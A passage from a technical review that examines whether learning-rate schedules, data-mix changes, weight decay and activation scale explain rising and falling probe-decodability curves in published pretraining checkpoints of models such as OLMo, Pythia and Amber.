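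The runs in each group shared a peak learning rate, so they probably had similar amounts of noise. Ajroldi and colleagues saw the order change between runs with different learning rates. Comparing checkpoints along one constant-rate trunk should therefore be safer than comparing runs at different rates, although a change in the size of the weights could still distort the comparison.

Curves can also cross for reasons that have little to do with decay. *ZEMA* (Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz, 2026) compares a new optimizer of the same name with AdamW under the same cosine schedule. After 0.26 billion tokens, AdamW's perplexity was 21.45 lower. The curves crossed at about 1.1 billion tokens, when the learning rate was still about 83% of its peak. At 1.57 billion tokens, with the rate near 60% of its peak, ZEMA's perplexity was 0.62 lower. It was 0.61 lower at the end, so the rest of the decay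 barely changed the gap.

In a smaller model trained on children's stories, though, ZEMA's lead shrank as the learning rate fell, and the two optimizers finished level. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) warns that comparing methods before the end of the schedule can favour the wrong one, because some benefit more than others from late decay. The ZEMA results show that the difference in benefit can vary with the model and data, even for the same two methods. A crossing between two methods' curves is evidence of a schedule effect only if changing the decay makes it appear, disappear or move.

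### What would make a probe curve reverse

A probe curve would reverse in the same way if a property looked less decodable at the later of two trunk checkpoints, but more decodable there once both had gone through the same decay. In the two-class model, let the ordinary variance within each class be 1, and let n be the extra variance that decay removes. If the later checkpoint has the larger separation m, it still scores lower on the trunk when:

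(1 + n_late) / (1 + n_early) > (m_late / m_early)²

When the separation grows by 20%, accuracy on the trunk falls only if the total variance grows by more than 44%. For example, suppose the separation m rises from 1.5 to 1.8 while n doubles from 2 to 4. Accuracy on the trunk falls from 0.807 to 0.790. After a full decay, the same two networks score 0.933 and 0.964, so the property had become easier to decode.

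This reversal requires the noise to have grown between the checkpoints and to blur the classes in a way that a refitted probe can't undo. On a constant-rate trunk, growing weights lower the effective learning rate, which works against such growth in the noise. But Ajroldi and colleagues found that decay tended to help more later in training, so noise may do more harm later even at a constant rate. However, they measured the loss, and noise along a particular direction, such as the one that separates true sentences from false ones, could behave differently.

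As the two-class model showed, a cosine schedule is more likely to exaggerate a rise or hide a real fall than to create a false fall. A reversal is more likely when a researcher compares two runs at different learning rates, because the run that has learned more may also be noisier.

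## What else changes when the learning rate changes?

A property can become harder to decode just as the learning rate starts to fall, even if the falling rate isn't the cause. Many developers switch to a different mix of training data at that point, and some also lengthen the context, the stretch of text the network reads at once. A lower rate also weakens weight decay and may let the network settle in sharper parts of the loss landscape. The probe can behave differently if the scale of the activations changes.

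### New data at the start of decay

Kumaresan, G and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, describe a Tamil-first language model that they trained from scratch under WSD. Several settings changed when the decay began:

| | Stable stage | Decay stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 43.5 billion | 6.5 billion |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 after warmup | Linear fall from 0.0003 to 0.00003 |
| Context, in tokens | 4,096 | 8,192 |
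| Instruction data | None | 23% of tokens |
| Tamil text from FineWeb-2, a filtered web collection | 9.2% of tokens | 25.8% of tokens |

The training loss dropped as the decay stage began. Kumaresan and colleagues point out that the learning rate, the data and the context length all changed at once, so the loss curve can't show how much each contributed. But the decay lasted 12,398 steps, so the learning rate had fallen by only 0.7% after the first 100. Any drop in loss within those steps must have come almost entirely from the new data or the longer context, and it may only mean that the new text was easier to predict.

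Probing avoids part of this problem because researchers can test the probe on the same labelled sentences at every checkpoint. But the network has learned from different text, as on the OpenCoder branch. According to Tu and colleagues, developers commonly add curated documents, instructions and long texts during this phase, so the problem affects many public models.

### Stage boundaries in OLMo 2 and OLMo-3

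The OLMo developers call the phase with curated data midtraining. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give enough detail to work out the learning rate on each side of the boundary, as a percentage of the peak:

| Model | End of first stage | Start of midtraining | Midtraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | About 19 | About 19 | Three of 50 billion tokens, averaged |
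| OLMo 2 13B | 10 | 10 | Three of 100 billion and one of 300 billion, averaged |
| OLMo 2 32B | About 11 | About 11 | Three of 100 billion and one of 300 billion, averaged |
| OLMo-3 7B | 10 | 69 | One of 100 billion |
| OLMo-3 32B | 10 | 35 | Two of 100 billion, averaged |

All these midtraining runs end at a learning rate of zero. OLMo 2's first stage used over 95% web text. About half of its midtraining mix was filtered web text, and the rest included mathematics, instructions and academic papers.

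When OLMo-3 7B began midtraining, its learning rate rose almost sevenfold and its batch size halved. Halving the batch size doubles the variance of the gradient noise, so the formula for the two-weight valley implies a hill component about 14 times as large. Early midtraining checkpoints could therefore look worse than the last pretraining checkpoint, then improve as the learning rate fell again. A plot of decodability might show this as a dip that the new data didn't cause.

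These settings also help to interpret the OLMo-3 7B truth probes. Their error fell over midtraining, as the learning rate went from a tenth of its peak, through the restart, to zero. The error then rose slightly in the released model. Between these two checkpoints, the developers extended the context from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens in a third stage of 50 billion tokens, which also ended at a rate of zero. A difference in the current learning rate therefore can't explain the small rise in error. If the rise is more than noise, the long documents or the further training could explain it.

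Context extension can change the activations even before training resumes. Ettinger and colleagues applied YaRN, which rescales how attention layers encode positions, to the layers that attend to the whole text. A researcher could measure the immediate effect by applying the new position settings to the last midtraining checkpoint and probing it without further training.

Averaging is another difference between a final model and earlier checkpoints. For OLMo-3 32B, the average of the two midtraining runs scored 2.9 points higher in mathematics than one run and 1.6 points higher than the other. Averaging alone might also improve a probe's results, so the individual runs are the right comparison for earlier checkpoints.

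### Separating the data from the rate

Walsh and colleagues tested several data mixes under the same decay. Each run started from the OLMo 2 7B checkpoint at 4 trillion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero over another 50 billion. One run kept the original pretraining mix. The scores below, in percent, cover multiple-choice tasks, tasks with written answers and 200 school mathematics problems:

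| Training after the checkpoint | Multiple choice | Written answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 63.2 | 28.5 |
| Decay on the pretraining mix | 74.0 | 64.5 | 27.0 |
| Decay on filtered web and reference text | 75.2 | 63.8 | 28.5 |
| Decay on filtered web, reference text, mathematics and instructions | 75.7 | 70.2 | 46.5 |

Decay on the old data produced 4.4 of the 6.1 points gained on multiple choice, but only 1.3 of the 7.0 gained on written answers. It produced no gain in mathematics. The run on old data added only 1.25% more training tokens, so most of its improvement probably came from the lower learning rate. These proportions suggest that a correction for the data, like one for missing decay, would have to be estimated separately for each property.

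The choice of data mix during decay can also make one ability appear to have declined. Ettinger and colleagues ran two decays of 100 billion tokens on deliberately unbalanced data. The model that saw no mathematics or code during decay scored 78.1 on non-scientific multiple-choice questions and 27.5 in mathematics. The model that saw plenty of both, but no question-answering or instruction data, scored 69.6 and 60.8, respectively. A researcher who probed only the second model might conclude that decay had harmed its knowledge of non-scientific subjects, when the missing data was responsible.

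The format of the training data can also affect a model's measured performance. When Ettinger and colleagues trained on chat examples with special markers between turns, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. The model had started to print the markers in its answers, which broke the scoring. With ordinary text in place of the markers, it scored 46.02. GSM8K scores the model's output, and a probe on its activations might have shown little change.

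Some training recipes make these changes at different times. *ArchSpace* (2026) switches a pretrained model to new data and a context of about 64,000 tokens at the same time. The learning rate warms up briefly, stays constant, and then decays over the last 20% of that stage. Checkpoints from just before and just after the decay share the same data mix and context length, so they are much easier to compare.

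### How much the late data can change

New data can't change a network much if the learning rate is tiny. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026) measured what finished models retained by running them on their training batches in the original order. They call a plot of the losses a training re-evaluation curve. Its lowest point marks the data that the finished model predicts best.

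In one experiment, a 610-million-parameter model trained at a constant learning rate for the first 70% of the run, and then the rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak. The ordinary training loss fell quickly after the change. But the re-evaluation curve was lowest just before the rate dropped and rose afterwards, which suggested that the model had retained the later batches less well.

Bergsma and colleagues tested this by training ten models that each saw the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of the run. The model that saw them just before the learning rate dropped had the lowest final loss on such text. When the rate instead fell linearly to zero, the best place for the code-rich text was near the end of the run, although the re-evaluation curve rose in the last steps.

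AdamW's update rule explains much of this. Bergsma and colleagues treat the final weights as a weighted sum of all the updates made during training. With λ as the weight-decay setting, the update at step i has the weight:

η_i λ × the product of (1 − η_j λ) over all later steps j

The first part measures how much the update initially contributed to the weights, and the product measures the fraction left after later weight decay. Suppose ηλ is 0.0001 before a hundredfold drop in the learning rate and 0.000001 for the next 3,000 steps. At the end of those steps, an update from just before the drop keeps 99.7% of its contribution. Each later update counts about a hundredth as much, so all 3,000 together count about as much as 30 steps at the old rate.

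The network also keeps changing after each update, which can make old updates less useful. Bergsma and colleagues therefore added a factor that discounts early data. With it, the shapes of the predicted and measured curves had a correlation of about 0.98 across model sizes.

Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models are an extreme case. In the last phase of training, Meta trained them on GSM8K's training problems, which helped the 8-billion-parameter model on the test problems but not the 405-billion-parameter one. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that this phase lasted only about three steps for the larger model, as the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero.

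New data is therefore a more plausible cause of a fall in a probe curve early in the decay, when the learning rate is still high, than later. OLMo-3 7B's midtraining began at 69% of the peak rate, so its new data could change the network a lot. But re-evaluation curves measure the loss on text the model has seen, and a property could stay decodable even if the model forgot the documents it learned the property from.

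### Sharper weights after decay

Sharpness is how sensitive a network is to small changes in its weights. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied sharpness to explain why some models forget more during fine-tuning when they have been pretrained for longer. They estimated it by adding a little random noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. In a 14-million-parameter model, this estimate closely followed the largest curvature of the loss.

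They applied the estimate to saved checkpoints from five language models. Two of these, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, were trained with WSD. In both, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall, much as curvature had in Belloni and colleagues' smaller networks. The theory predicts this increase, because the stability limit on curvature, about 2/η, rises as the learning rate η falls.

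Rofin and colleagues then tried to produce the effect themselves by training two copies of SmolLM3 for another 2,000 steps, starting from step 3.8 million. They kept the learning rate constant for one copy and lowered it to zero over the last 1,000 steps for the other. Sharpness changed similarly in both copies and even seemed to fall slightly.

Rofin and colleagues suggest that 2,000 steps may have been too few, or that their substitute training data may have disturbed the result. But if new data can hide a rise in sharpness, new data during an original decay could also have caused part of a rise. They don't claim to have shown causation, and their controlled test doesn't support it.

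Higher sharpness alone wouldn't lower a refitted probe's accuracy, because the probe reads activations from the exact saved weights. Sharpness matters when researchers disturb the weights before probing. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps at a fixed rate and compared the main directions of the activations before and after. Those directions turned by a constant amount for checkpoints from the stable phase, and by much more for checkpoints from the decay. A frozen probe carried through fine-tuning would therefore be more likely to fail on a decayed checkpoint than on a stable one, even if it had worked equally well on both before fine-tuning. Noise-tolerance studies like Reblitz-Richardson's disturb the activations rather than the weights, so this result doesn't transfer to them directly.

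### Weaker weight decay

Weight decay shrinks weights in proportion to the learning rate, so the shrinkage weakens as the rate falls. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that the strength of weight decay affects linear probes. They pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters with different values of the weight-decay coefficient λ, then trained probes at each layer to recognize the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles.

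Stronger weight decay generally gave higher probe accuracy at every layer, in all five combinations of model and training length, though a slightly higher setting sometimes gave similar or slightly lower accuracy. The benefit to probes didn't depend on a lower validation loss. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with the longest training, raising the weight decay λ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the validation loss from 2.609 to 2.706.

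If weight decay has the same effect over short periods, a falling learning rate could make a property harder to read by weakening weight decay. Lowering the learning rate linearly to zero halves the total shrinkage compared with the same number of steps at the constant rate. But Han and colleagues changed λ for entire runs, so their results don't show what happens when shrinkage weakens only near the end. A direct test would keep the learning rate constant on a branch and lower λ along the learning rate's usual decay curve. If probe accuracy fell there too, weaker shrinkage would be enough to explain the drop.

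A restart can have the opposite effect. If OLMo-3 7B used OLMo 2's weight decay setting of λ = 0.1, midtraining would have shrunk a weight that received no gradients by 39%. At the first stage's final learning rate, the same number of steps would have shrunk it by 13%.

### A probe that trains differently

A change in activation scale can still affect a refitted probe if its training includes a penalty or stops after a fixed number of steps. For example, two equally common classes might differ on two features with independent noise. In the first feature, the classes average −0.2 and +0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class. In the second, they average −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 2. The first feature alone allows 97.7% accuracy, the second alone 69.1%, and the best linear combination of the two 98.0%.

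Now fit two linear probes to predict labels of −1 and +1. One minimizes the mean squared error plus 0.01 times the sum of its squared weights. The other has no penalty but takes only 500 steps of gradient descent from zero, with a step size of 0.1. Shrinking both features by the same factor gives these accuracies, in percent:

| Activation scale | Probe with a penalty | Probe with 500 steps | Either probe, standardized features |
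|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| ½ | 95.0 | 96.9 | 98.0 |
| ¼ | 83.2 | 84.1 | 98.0 |

For the first probe, halving the activations quadruples the penalty for making the same predictions. For the second, it has the same effect as cutting the step size to a quarter. Both probes then rely too much on the second feature, which is easy to use because its values are large but only weakly predicts the class. A change in scale could have had the same effect on Dremov and colleagues' next-token probes, which were also trained for a fixed number of steps.

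Standardizing removes the problem in this example. For each checkpoint, the researcher subtracts every feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed on the probe's training examples. If a fall in accuracy disappears after standardizing, the scale of the activations caused it. If the fall remains, a weaker penalty and longer training are still worth trying, because standardizing doesn't correct every change of scale. Standardizing a frozen probe's inputs with the new checkpoint's means and standard deviations partly refits the probe, so its accuracy with the old values should be reported too.

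A researcher could check for each of these effects as follows:

| Confound | Curve it could produce | Measurement that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| New data mix | Jump or fall soon after the switch | Decay a second branch on the old mix |
| Longer context | Sudden shift, especially for a frozen probe | Apply the new position settings to the earlier checkpoint and probe it without training |
| Late data at a tiny rate | A newly taught property barely appears | Give a copy the same data before the rate drops |
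| Learning-rate restart between stages | Dip followed by recovery | Probe several checkpoints within the stage and record their rates and batch sizes |
| Averaged final weights | Jump at the last point | Probe the individual runs before averaging |
| Greater sharpness | Fall that appears only after fine-tuning or added weight noise | Probe before and after the disturbance, on trunk and branch |
| Weaker weight decay | Gradual fall late in the run | Lower only λ on a constant-rate branch |
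| Change in activation scale | Rise or fall that follows the size of the activations | Standardize the features, then vary the penalty and the number of probe steps |

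## Which published rise-and-fall curves could be schedule artifacts?

Few published curves show probe accuracy rising and then falling during pretraining. More often, accuracy rises and levels off while another measure declines, such as the amount of noise a probe can tolerate or an estimate of mutual information. Those declines may not mean that a property became harder to decode. Several of the studies leave out the learning-rate schedule, so readers have to consult the report on the model to work out how the learning rate was changing when the curve peaked.

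### Accuracy that rose and levelled off

*Probing Across Time* (2021) describes an early experiment of this kind, which probed checkpoints of a RoBERTa model pretrained from scratch to fill in masked words. The probes showed that the model learned linguistic knowledge quickly and kept it, learned facts and common sense more slowly, and generally did not acquire reasoning in a stable way.

Unstable learning is different from a rise and fall. Any noisy curve has a highest point, and later readings will usually be lower. If true accuracy is flat over 20 checkpoints and each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest reading will be about 3.7 points above the last one on average. A high learning rate could contribute to this scatter, in which case the reasoning scores should become steadier as the rate falls. If they stay just as erratic to the end, small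 test sets or unstable probes are more likely causes.

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) compared five training runs from MultiBERTs, a set of BERT language models with published checkpoints. Each run started from different random weights and lasted 2 million steps. The first published checkpoint after the start was at step 20,000, when many scores were already close to their final values, so they retrained the opening of each run and saved 29 more checkpoints.

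Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used linear probes on a learned weighted average of all the layers, covering nine tasks ranging from parts of speech to question answering. The scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and more slowly after that. The team describes no fall on any task.

The schedule in their appendix warms up for 10,000 steps and then decays until the end of training, so the steep rise ended just as warmup did. Warmup may have determined when the rise ended, but a language model would probably learn a lot in its first 10,000 steps under any schedule. The five runs can't distinguish these explanations because they all had the same warmup. If progress depends on the sum of the learning rates, the steep rise should end at about step 6,000 with a 2,000-step warmup to the same peak, and at about step 14,000 with a 20,000-step warmup.

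A probe on a single layer might have given a different result. The probes' layer weights show where the information for each task was easiest to read, and that location moved during training. All nine tasks shifted into the lower half of the network between steps 100 and 1,000, then moved up again. By step 500,000, topic information had settled in lower layers, while sentiment information had moved to higher ones. Topic accuracy at one upper layer could therefore rise and fall even if the network as a whole lost no information.

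In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) probed all 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter language model. At each of the 32 layers of each checkpoint, they fitted new linear probes for five properties of a sentence, which were whether it was true, toxic, respectful of privacy, stereotyped, or altered by randomly changing the case of its letters. Accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers. The first 60 checkpoints of an OLMo model gave a similar result. Qian and colleagues report no fall in accuracy for either model.

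The schedule comes from Amber's developers. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, describe a 2,000-step warmup and a cosine decay to a tenth of the peak. Each step used 2,240 passages of 2,048 tokens, and the checkpoints divide 1.26 trillion tokens into 360 equal parts, so they are about 762 steps apart. The learning rate at some of them was:

| Amber checkpoint | Approximate step | Learning rate, % of peak |
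|---|---|---|
| 1 | 762 | 38 |
| 3 | 2,290 | 100 |
| 80 | 61,000 | 90 |
| 180 | 137,000 | 56 |
| 360 | 274,000 | 10 |

Accuracy stayed roughly level as the learning rate fell by 90%. If oscillation had strongly masked these properties, accuracy should have risen steadily throughout the cosine decay. Masking was therefore probably weak, unless a real loss of class separation offset that rise.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues report that Amber's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, seemed to decrease during training. Qian and colleagues built their truth probes from the same questions, and the probes' accuracy showed no such trend over the same period. A falling benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a property has become less decodable.

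### Mutual information in Amber

Qian and colleagues did find a rise and fall in another quantity. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells us about another. For each layer they estimated two versions of it:

- I(T, Y) is the information that the layer's activations, T, carry about the label, Y.
- I(T, X) is the information that they carry about X, the activations of the first layer, which stand in for the input.

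I(T, Y) kept rising, apart from some fluctuation for toxicity. I(T, X) rose briefly and then fell for the rest of training. Qian and colleagues interpret this as a short phase of fitting the data followed by a long phase of compression, in which the network discards irrelevant detail. On this account, later checkpoints carry more information about the property.

In the published checkpoints, I(T, X) only seemed to fall. The rise appeared after Qian and colleagues retrained the model up to the first checkpoint and saved it more often. I(T, X) therefore peaked at or before step 762, when the learning rate was at most 38% of its maximum. I(T, X) kept falling while the learning rate rose to its maximum and then decayed, so learning-rate decay can't have started the decline, although it could have affected how fast the decline continued. The rise and the fall come from separate training runs,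 so the two parts of the curve may not line up exactly.

There is a further problem with the estimate itself. Mutual information is hard to compute for long lists of numbers, so Qian and colleagues used a substitute called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. It checks whether sentences that lie close together in one set of activations also lie close together in the other. It converts the distance d between two sentences into a similarity:

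similarity = exp(−d² / (2σ²))

The bandwidth σ sets what counts as close, and Qian and colleagues chose it from values between 50 and 400. Now take the simplest possible dataset, with two equally common sentences that are a distance d apart in both layers. Either layer identifies the sentence perfectly, so the mutual information is one bit at any distance. HSIC, however, equals:

(1 − exp(−d² / (2σ²)))² / 4

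With σ at 50, HSIC is 0.0001 when d is 10, 0.039 when d is 50 and 0.187 when d is 100. The estimate depends heavily on activation scale, even though the information is the same in all three cases.

Small activations could explain why the estimated I(T, X) was close to zero in the untrained network. They seem a simpler explanation than the one Qian and colleagues give, which is that the network fails to preserve relevant information. Even in an untrained network, the residual stream carries much of the input to the later layers. Scale could also explain the later fall. If the first layer's activations shrank during training, I(T, X) could fall at the deeper layers while I(T, Y) kept rising, because I(T, Y) doesn't use the first layer. Repeating the estimate with every layer's activations rescaled to the same size would test this.

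### Overlap between tasks in MultiBERTs

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also found that the overlap between different tasks rises and then falls. Each of their probes uses a subspace, which is a set of directions in activation space. They measured the angles between the subspaces for different tasks, where 0° means that two tasks use the same directions and 90° means that they share none. Related tasks, such as parts of speech and grammatical dependencies, overlapped even in the untrained networks. The overlap was clearest between steps 10,000 and 100,000 and weakened towards the end of training.

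The learning rate followed a similar course. It peaked at step 10,000. If it then decayed linearly, it was still at 95% of its peak at step 100,000 and fell to zero by step 2 million. The overlap was therefore strongest when the rate was highest. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that the tasks first share information and later specialize, but the falling learning rate could produce the same pattern.

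They do comment on the schedule when they report a related measurement, how far each task's subspace turned from one checkpoint to the next. The subspaces turned about 45° while scores rose steeply and between 5° and 20° at the end. They note that the size of the turns did not strictly follow the learning rate, and that some larger changes came when the rate was low. This is only weak evidence about the overlap, since a subspace can turn a long way while staying just as close to those of other tasks.

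The probe directions for two tasks can separate while both probes improve, so the weakening doesn't imply that anything became harder to decode. Most of the scores were still rising slowly. The angles also vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the schedule. Probes for the same task at the same step were more than 80° apart in networks started from different random weights.

### Noise tolerance in OLMo-2 1B

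Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-2 1B has the best-documented rise and fall during pretraining, in the noise tolerance of its probes for morally loaded sentences. Averages over all 16 layers, and over the early, middle and late layers separately, were:

| Step | Accuracy | Noise tolerance, all layers | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.731 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
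| 4,000 | 0.942 | 18.3 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.946 | 18.4 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 44.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.948 | 10.6 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 22.0 |
| 36,000 | 0.953 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 10.0 |

Noise tolerance fell by 75% between steps 10,000 and 36,000, but decoding accuracy on the clean activations did not fall.

The position of the peak is uncertain. Reblitz-Richardson tried seven noise levels from 0.1 to 100, each about three times the one before, so a layer's tolerance can only change in large jumps. The late-layer averages are consistent with a group of five layers that were all at 30 at step 4,000, one of which had moved to 100 by step 10,000. If that layer had stayed at 30, the overall average at step 10,000 would have been 14.1, and the peak would have been at step 4,000. The early and middle layers were already declining by step 10,000.

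Reblitz-Richardson's description of the models leaves out the learning-rate schedule. Amber and OpenCoder both had a 2,000-step warmup. If OLMo-2 1B did too, its learning rate had already been at its peak for 2,000 to 8,000 steps when noise tolerance was highest. Warmup could have ended when tolerance was highest only if it lasted at least 4,000 steps.

A second probe classified sentences whose moral meaning depends on a combination of words, such as lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" someone. Its noise tolerance rose from 0.94 at step 2,000 to 3.47 at step 3,000 and peaked at 5.11 at step 5,000. With a 2,000-step warmup, most of this rise would have come after the learning rate stopped increasing.

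Learning-rate decay is an unlikely cause of the later decline. Larger models in the family used cosine schedules, with a peak rate of 0.0009 for the 13-billion-parameter model according to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025). At step 36,000, the 1B model had trained on about 76 billion of the 2.2 trillion tokens that Reblitz-Richardson reports for the full run. If the 1B model also used a cosine schedule of that length, its rate would still have been above 99% of its peak.

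Activation scale explains most of the decline in noise tolerance. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to the same size at every checkpoint and refitted the probes, mean noise tolerance rose from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. For the second probe, raw noise tolerance fell from 6.6 to 1.8 after accuracy levelled off, while the rescaled value rose from 4.1 to 5.9. The activations had evidently shrunk, so the same amount of noise disrupted the probes more.

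The decline had passed a replication test before this correction. Reblitz-Richardson had decided in advance to count it as real if the second probe's tolerance fell by at least 1.0 between steps 7,000 and 30,000, and by more than the variation between four random seeds. It fell by 2.19, and the largest standard deviation between seeds was 0.84. But the seeds changed only which sentences were used to train and test the probe. All four sets of measurements came from the same network, so their agreement shows that the measurement is repeatable but doesn't show that its interpretation is right or that another training run would give the same curve.

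Raw tolerance fell in the early, middle and late layers alike, and rescaling removed the overall trend, which suggests that the scale within layers changed over time. Reblitz-Richardson still recommends the raw measure for comparing checkpoints at a fixed layer, on the grounds that the layer's scale doesn't vary.

Even a short fine-tuning run can change the scale of a model's activations. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of an early checkpoint, one on stories with a moral, one on bare moral statements and one on ordinary text. Activations in the model trained on moral statements were about 10% smaller than in the other two. After rescaling, that model was still the least tolerant of noise, but the difference was about two thirds smaller.

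It is unclear why the activations shrank. Weight decay is one possible cause, because it can keep shrinking weights while the learning rate is constant. At the 13B model's peak learning rate and a weight decay of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradients shrinks by 63% in about 11,000 steps. That is a plausible time scale for this decline, though the 1B model may have had a different peak rate.

The larger OLMo-3 7B showed no such fall. Its mean noise tolerance rose from 5.29 at step 353,000 to 6.19 at step 1.4 million, while its learning rate decayed to a tenth of its peak. However, Reblitz-Richardson measured only five checkpoints of this model and tested noise levels only up to 10, so a fall from 30 to 10 in the late layers, like the one in the smaller model, would not have shown up.

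### The last layer of small Pythia models

Gjinika, Arici and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis on How Pre-Trained Language Models Learn Different Aspects*, report a decline much later in training. They probed Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on five tasks. Four were to spot grammatical errors, and the fifth was to distinguish jokes from headlines and other plain sentences. In the last layer of the two smaller models, scores on every task but one fell noticeably after about 150 to 180 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. The exception mixed several kinds of error, and every model did poorly on it throughout.

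These scores measure compression, not accuracy. Gjinika and colleagues trained a probe, a small network with two hidden layers, on a tiny share of the labelled sentences, tested it on the next share, added that share to the training set and repeated. They summed the errors, measured in bits, and divided the number of labels by that sum. A probe that learns nothing scores about 1. With 4,000 labels, a score of 8 means a total of 500 bits, and a score of 4 means 1,000 bits.

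Compression is higher when a probe learns from fewer examples, so it can change a lot while accuracy barely changes. At the end of training, accuracy on one of the grammar tasks averaged 97.55% across the layers of the 160-million-parameter model, but their compression scores ranged from 2.1 to 10. A fall in compression shows that a property has become harder to learn from the activations, and a change in the activations' scale could be part of the reason.

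Gjinika and colleagues don't mention the learning rate. If it followed a cosine decay from its peak to a tenth of that value, it would have been at about 56% of the peak after 150 billion tokens and 42% after 180 billion. The published curve began to decline where a cosine schedule falls fastest, but such a schedule has no abrupt change there.

Other results count against a schedule effect. The cosine schedule would have lowered the learning rate for every layer, yet the 160-million-parameter model's middle and upper layers showed no such decline. The last layer of the 410-million-parameter model was also mostly stable, although some of its inner layers declined slightly. Oscillation can't explain the fall, because it should fade as the learning rate decreases. For the schedule to be the cause, the decay would have to damage the last layer directly, and only in small models.

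Gjinika and colleagues suggest that the last layer specializes in the network's own training task and forgets other linguistic information. They call this task masked language modelling, but the idea works equally well for next-token prediction, which is how Pythia models are trained. A small model with little spare capacity might have to forget more. Li, Agrawal and colleagues' finding that Pythia's representations became more concentrated late in training also fits this idea. But neither explanation rules out the learning rate as the trigger, because there is one training run for each of the three model sizes, and all three runs use a decaying schedule.

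### Rising accuracy in larger Pythia models

Other probes on Pythia kept improving through the same part of training. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave the models a list that paired names with tasks, followed by distracting text, and asked for the task that belonged to one of the names. With six pairs in the list, guessing among them gives an accuracy of 0.167. Their linear probes read a fixed middle layer, and they fitted a new probe at every checkpoint:

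| Pythia model | Checkpoints | Rank correlation of accuracy with training step |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 9 | −0.24 |
| 410 million | 10 | 0.47 |
| 1 billion | 14 | 0.89 |
| 1.4 billion | 7 | 1.00 |
| 6.9 billion | 7 | 0.96 |

The two smallest models stayed near chance, and their trends are not statistically significant. The other three ended with accuracies between 0.65 and 0.71. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose at every checkpoint. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a correlation of 0.96 means that only one pair of neighbouring checkpoints was out of order. A second implementation, which used every public checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, showed a rise from 0.261 to 0.972.

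Ravulapalli and Chadha discarded an older plot that used test accuracy to pick the best layer, which can inflate individual points on a curve. They also treat a similar rise in OLMo-2 1B and 13B as provisional because the code for those probes is missing.

These curves show that probe accuracy doesn't have to fall under a Pythia schedule. The schedule could still have affected the curves, because a cosine decay can exaggerate a rise.

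In Ravulapalli and Chadha's reinforcement-learning run on a version of OLMo-3 7B, accuracy did fall, by 0.150 for the frozen probe and 0.072 for the refitted ones. The frozen probe's accuracy fell at every checkpoint. The reported p-value of 0.0004 is consistent with seven checkpoints, because two of the 5,040 possible orderings of seven values steadily rise or steadily fall.

The decline in the refitted probe's accuracy is less certain. In a separate analysis of five checkpoints from the same training run, Ravulapalli and Chadha found no trend in the refitted probe's accuracy over 2,400 steps. They don't give the learning rate. A restart at a high rate should cause a quick drop, whereas the frozen probe's accuracy declined gradually. But the data and the training objective also changed, so knowing the schedule wouldn't be enough to identify the cause. The curve also starts at its highest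 point, so it shows a fall without a rise.

### Sorting the cases

A schedule effect is plausible where the learning rate changed substantially while decodability fell and no measurement supports a better explanation. It is unlikely where the rate was nearly constant. The remaining cases cannot be decided because the schedule is missing, the measure is ambiguous, or decodability may not have really fallen.

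Timing alone can make a schedule artifact plausible, but it can't prove one. Warmup ended at step 1,430 in Pythia, step 2,000 in Amber and OpenCoder, and step 10,000 in MultiBERTs. Many properties become decodable in the same range of steps, so an early peak will often fall near the end of warmup by chance. Later in a cosine schedule, the learning rate is always falling, so every late decline in decodability coincides with decay.

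| Curve | Peak | Fall | Learning rate during the fall | Training runs | Schedule effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between tasks, MultiBERTs | Steps 10,000 to 100,000 | Weaker by the end | From near its peak to the end of decay | 5 | Plausible |
| Last-layer compression, Pythia 70M and 160M | 150 to 180 billion tokens | Clear on four of five tasks | From about half its peak to a tenth, if cosine | 1 per size | Plausible, with evidence against |
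| Noise tolerance, OLMo-2 1B | Steps 4,000 to 10,000 | 75%, mostly from activation scale | Nearly constant, if cosine | 1 | Unlikely |
| Probe margin, OpenCoder | Near 84 billion tokens, among three checkpoints | 10% | Constant | 1 | Unlikely |
| I(T, X), Amber | At or before step 762 | Continues to the end | Rising, then falling | 2, joined | Undecidable |
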